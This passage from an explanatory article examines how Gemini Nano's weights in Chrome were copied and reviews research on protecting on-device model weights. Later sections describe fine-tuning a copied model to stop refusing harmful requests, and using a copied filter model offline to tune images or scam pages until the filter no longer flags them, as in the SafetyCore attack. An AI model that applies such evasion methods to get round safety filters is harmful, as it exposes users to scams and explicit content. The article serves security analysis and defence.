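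The difference in Google's reaction is still understandable. The Gemini models on its servers are far more capable than Nano, and companies that clone them may compete with Google. Google can also block the accounts of people who try to clone those models, while anyone with a copy of Nano can collect unlimited answers offline. Ars Technica found Google's complaint somewhat one-sided, since Google had trained Gemini on material from the internet without permission. In 2023, Google's Bard chatbot team was also accused of using ChatGPT's answers as training data. Google denied this but reportedly stopped using the data.

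Google's known public statement about weights.bin, made in May 2026, concerned users who did not want the file. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome downloaded the model without asking and downloaded it again if the user deleted it. Engadget's reporter deleted the folder and saw the file return within minutes. Hanff argued that the practice might violate European privacy law, and estimated that delivering the file to 500 million devices would emit about 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

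Google replied that it had offered Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model supports scam detection and functions for developers "without sending your data to the cloud". It added that in February 2026 it began introducing a setting that deletes the model and prevents further downloads. Engadget called the setting relatively easy to use, but Android Authority's reporter could not find it in Chrome on a Mac.

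## What research shows about protecting weights on consumer devices

Chromium's security guidelines treat hiding weights from Chrome's users as impossible. Researchers have tested this view for years, mostly on phones. The weights must be in the device's memory in usable form while the model runs, and an owner with enough skill can usually read that memory. To keep the weights secret, a company has to make reading them too difficult to be worthwhile, or keep them somewhere the owner cannot reach. It also has to stop everyone, because one skilled person can post a copy for all the others.

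### Encryption and obfuscation

The simplest defence is to encrypt the model file and have the app decrypt it at load time. This would have stopped people from getting a usable weights.bin with a file manager. But to run the model offline, the app needs the key on the device, and the decrypted weights end up in memory.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. They found 1,468 apps with on-device models, of which 602, or 41 percent, stored them unencrypted. The researchers then ran apps with encrypted models on their own phone and searched its memory for the decrypted versions. Using deliberately simple tools, they recovered models from 66 percent of these apps. Some developers had encrypted a model several times, but this did not help because the app had to undo every layer before using the model.

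Most of these were small commercial models for jobs such as recognizing faces and bank cards, and some developers may protect their models better now. Huang, Zheng and colleagues note in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, that extraction can still be difficult when developers use custom encryption or custom software to run the model. Encryption therefore stops casual copying and some automated tools, but probably not a determined expert.

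Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand or reuse while still letting it run. Huang and colleagues report how several tools affect a model's speed and memory use. DynaMO alters the weights and the operations that use them so that the changes cancel out when the model runs. With DynaMO, an attacker could extract 52.52 percent of the weights, down from 98.76 percent, but the model used 28.1 percent more memory. ModelObfuscator slowed the model by only about 1 percent but increased memory use by about 20 percent.

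An obfuscated model must still give the same answers as the original, so someone who watches it run can work out what it does. A copier may not even need to, because people can reuse an obfuscated model without understanding it, as Sun and colleagues point out. Something similar happened with Gemini Nano, although Google may not have intended it. The unpublished architecture stopped people from converting the model for research software, but they could still load the original file in MediaPipe.

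### Hiding the whole model in the processor

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the device and from the device's owner. On phones with Arm chips, it is usually TrustZone. A company can send an encrypted model that the phone decrypts only inside this environment, so the usable weights are never in memory that the owner's software can read.

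The main drawback is that models run more slowly. Phone makers designed these environments for small jobs, and models in them normally can't use the graphics processor or the neural processor, a chip for AI calculations. According to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), hiding a whole model this way can make it up to 50 times slower.

Engineers have since removed much of this overhead. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran language models of up to 8 billion parameters inside TrustZone on a small Arm computer. The largest took up about 8 GB. Permanently reserving that much memory would leave too little for other apps on many phones, but simply loading the model on demand added 11.6 seconds before the first token. Without the neural processor, reading a 512-token prompt took another 164 seconds.

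TZ-LLM starts calculating with the first layers while it is still loading and decrypting the later ones, and it gives the secure area temporary use of the neural processor. On average, the first token took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer than on an unprotected system that also loaded the model from storage, and later tokens came 1.3 to 4.9 percent more slowly. Compared with a system that always keeps the weights in memory, TZ-LLM was up to 8.5 times slower to produce the first token, though only 13 to 19 percent slower with 512-token prompts.

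So a phone can probably hide a model of Nano's size from software its owner runs, with tolerable overhead. Wang and colleagues did not try to stop physical attacks, or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so someone with the right equipment could read the weights from the memory chips. Few people would go to that trouble for a small model, but one person who did could share the weights with everyone else.

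Chrome runs on computers from many manufacturers and cannot set up its own secure area in TrustZone without their help. TrustZone is also a feature of Arm chips, which most Windows PCs do not have. Intel had a similar technology, SGX, but began dropping it from its consumer processors in 2021. Nvidia makes graphics processors that can keep a model hidden, but mainly for data centres. Google therefore could not have protected Nano with such hardware on most of the computers that ran Chrome in 2024.

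### Hiding part of the model

A less demanding approach is to hide only the most important part of the model and run the rest on the ordinary graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues tested five such designs, which hid, for instance, the last layer, the first four layers or the largest 1 percent of the weights. They then tried to copy the protected model using the exposed part, a public model and a limited number of the protected model's answers. These copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made without the exposed part, whereas perfect protection would have made that part useless. When nothing was hidden, the copies were 4.24 times as accurate.

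The partial designs failed because companies often make a private model by training a public one a little further. This changes weights throughout the model, so the private changes aren't confined to one part, and an attacker can fill in the hidden parts from the public version. Zhang and colleagues proposed leaving the public model unchanged and training small private additions that fit in the secure area. In their tests, this protected the model as well as hiding all of it would, with less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier partial designs.

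Other designs disguise the weights before sending them to the graphics processor. Suppose a weight is 3 and the secure area adds a secret mask of 5, so the graphics processor receives 8. For an input of 2, the graphics processor returns 16, and the secure area subtracts 2 × 5 to get the correct answer, 6. But if every weight has its own random mask, computing the correction takes as much work as the original multiplication, so using the graphics processor saves no work. Practical schemes therefore use masks with a simple structure, or shuffle and rescale the weights, and attackers can exploit the resulting patterns.

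Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, attacked five published schemes for disguising model weights, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters that classified texts or images. The copies they made were about 90 percent accurate on average. An attacker with the undisguised weights would have reached 91 percent, while one with only a public model and the same small amount of data would have reached 63 percent. Changing the masks often, as many of these schemes do, can help the attacker by providing several disguised versions of the same weights to compare.

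Zhou and colleagues also designed a new scheme that lowered the average to 62 percent, but they tested it only against their existing attack. Their prototype was also slow, taking about 0.9 seconds to run one block of a 110-million-parameter model. The graphics processor's calculations took about 5 milliseconds of that, and most of the rest was spent moving data and removing the masks. A commercial version would presumably be faster.

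Other researchers have found similar problems. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another successful attack on ArrowCloak, one of the five schemes, only a year after its designers published it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in schemes that prepare their masks in advance to save time.

These results may not apply fully to the Nano that users copied in 2024. Zhang et al. and Zhou et al. both assumed that the attacker had the public model that the private one was based on, and Google had not published one for that Nano. Nano 4, which is based on the open Gemma 4, is much more like the models in the experiments.

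Google could instead keep a few layers on its own servers, leaving the file on the user's disk incomplete. But the model would stop working offline. If it produced one token at a time and each needed a 50-millisecond round trip to the server, it could not exceed 20 tokens per second on any computer. The server would also receive intermediate results that might reveal what the user had typed. This would remove most of the benefits of running the model on the device, and the shielding experiments suggest that attackers could sometimes replace the missing layers anyway.

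### Watermarking

A watermark can help an owner prove that a suspect model is a copy, though it does not prevent copying. *THEMIS* (2025) describes a tool that changes selected weights so that the model gives preset answers to secret inputs. The owner can then test a rival's product without seeing its weights. Huang and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of the watermarks worked and that the tool could mark models from 327 of 403 apps. Watermarking could reduce accuracy by up to 12.76 percent when the owner lacked labelled data. Converting the model to another format, or placing software between it and the user, can also alter the preset answers.

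A watermark would not have helped Google much against the people who posted Nano, since they openly said where the file came from. It might help against a company that secretly built Nano into a product.

### What Microsoft, Apple and Google chose

Microsoft largely avoided the problem with its Edge browser, which also offers web pages a Prompt API. Edge installs Phi-4-mini, whose weights Microsoft had already published under the MIT licence, so a competitor gains nothing new by copying them from a user's disk.

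Apple keeps its models in system folders that are harder to reach than Chrome's. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems, including copies of the same model for different devices. These were small models for tasks such as filtering text messages and predicting battery use. The researchers could read the weights in 368 cases. The others may also be unencrypted, since the researchers found no encryption in any format they recognized. Reading the models required either a jailbroken device, meaning one with Apple's restrictions removed, or a copy of the operating system, which Apple distributes publicly.

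Apple seals the system folders, which stops people from changing the files but not from reading them. The researchers sent Apple three reports, one about a crash and two about leaks of internal labels and file locations. Apple replied that none of these crossed a security boundary. The researchers did not report the readable weights, so Apple's position on those is less clear.

This census does not establish how Apple stores its on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters according to Apple (2025). Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page offers developers a toolkit for training their own adapters for that model. Training an adapter normally requires the base model's weights, so Apple probably gave developers a copy in some form. In June 2026, a reply in the *Adapter Training Toolkit* thread on Apple's developer forum announced, without giving a reason, that Apple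 would no longer support adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems.

On Android, Nano belongs to the system service AICore. Google's documentation for AICore emphasizes the privacy of users' data, which the service protects by having no direct internet access and keeping different apps' requests apart. Android also prevents ordinary apps from reading the service's files, so Nano is harder to copy from a phone than from Chrome's folder. However, someone who takes full control of the phone can bypass this restriction. Some newer Android phones can run software in a protected virtual machine, which hides its memory even from the main operating system, but Google is not known to run Nano in one.

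### What people can do with a copied model

Google cannot control what people do with Nano outside Chrome, including training it to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 70B, a much larger open-weight model, to refuse only about 1 percent of the harmful requests in their tests. They spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor. Nobody is known to have done the same with the copied Nano, which would have been difficult without a working conversion.

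Weights can also reveal information about the training data. When Zhang and colleagues tried to tell whether examples had been in a model's training set, they were 1.36 times as accurate with the weights exposed as with the whole model hidden. This matters most for models trained on private records. There is no sign that anyone has extracted private data from Nano.

No known harm involves the posted copies of Nano. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because a copy running offline sends nothing to Google and a scammer has no reason to mention which model wrote a message. But the copying probably made little difference to people who wanted a small model for harmful purposes, because they could already download comparable ones with better documentation and working tools for further training.

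A copy of Nano is more useful to someone trying to get past a filter that depends on it. Chrome uses Nano to detect scams, and a scammer with a copy could rewrite a fraudulent page offline until the model no longer flagged it, without Google seeing any of the attempts. Dejan discovered the approximate scam detection prompt, which would make such tests more realistic.

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on another Google filter, SafetyCore, an Android service that Google Messages uses to blur nude images. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) copied the service's model from a phone and used the copy to make small changes to harmless pictures. They sent three of these pictures to an Android phone, and Google Messages blurred them all. They wrote that the same method would let explicit pictures through, but did not show this for ethical reasons.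 The researchers work for Skyld AI, a security company with an interest in the subject, but the blurred pictures are direct evidence that the attack worked.

Fooling Chrome's scam detection would probably be harder, because changes to a scam's text must leave it persuasive to the victim, while slight changes to an image can be invisible. Google also said in May 2025 that Nano checks a suspicious page for signals such as its apparent purpose, and that Google's Safe Browsing service then makes the final decision. A scammer with a copy of Nano can test a page against the model at home, but not against Safe Browsing. No one is known to have used a copy of Nano against Chrome's scam detection.

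A filter can also fail when nobody has copied its weights. Agyemang and colleagues wrote ten phishing messages and gave them to Apple's text message classifiers, which labelled eight or nine of them as ordinary transactional messages. The sample was small, and the researchers did not test where the messages would land in a real inbox.

### Whether to treat shipped weights as public

The best-known work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. It lists 38 ways to steal the weights of the most advanced models and defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable governments. One of its main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, which a company cannot do if it ships the model to consumers. Most of RAND's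 other advice, such as vetting employees, does not help once the file is on a user's laptop.

It therefore seems sensible for a developer to ask whether it would be willing to publish such a model's weights. The developer would test what the model can do after someone has trained away its refusals, and assume that anyone trying to evade a filter has a copy of the model. It would have to do this before release, because Chrome can replace the model in its own folder but not the copies people have made. The extra work is modest for a company like Google, which faces the same decision whenever it releases a Gemma model.

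A secure area like the one in *TZ-LLM* can make a model's weights much harder to copy. A company that controls the hardware, and whose model would do little damage if it leaked, can therefore reasonably choose not to treat its shipped model as public. This reasoning does not apply to weights that a browser stores in a readable file.

A developer cannot assume that a model of this size is too weak to be dangerous and treat the assessment as a formality. The 2024 version of Nano very probably was too weak, but small models have improved quickly. In late 2023, the paper that introduced GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, reported a best result of 39 percent with GPT-4. In August 2025, Alibaba reported 65.8 percent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, about as many as the larger version of Nano in Chrome. The two results may not come from exactly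 the same set of questions, and answering exam questions is not the same as helping someone cause serious harm. Still, a laptop can now run models that do better on such tests than the leading model of 2023 did.

Even if a small model is harmless in this sense, its weights can still matter when it works as a filter. SafetyCore's model only sorts images into categories, so nobody could use it to write a phishing message or plan an attack, but copying it was useful because Google relied on it to decide which pictures to blur. For scam detection, Google has already limited the damage a copy could do by leaving the final decision to its servers, but this requires sending some information about suspicious pages from the user's computer.
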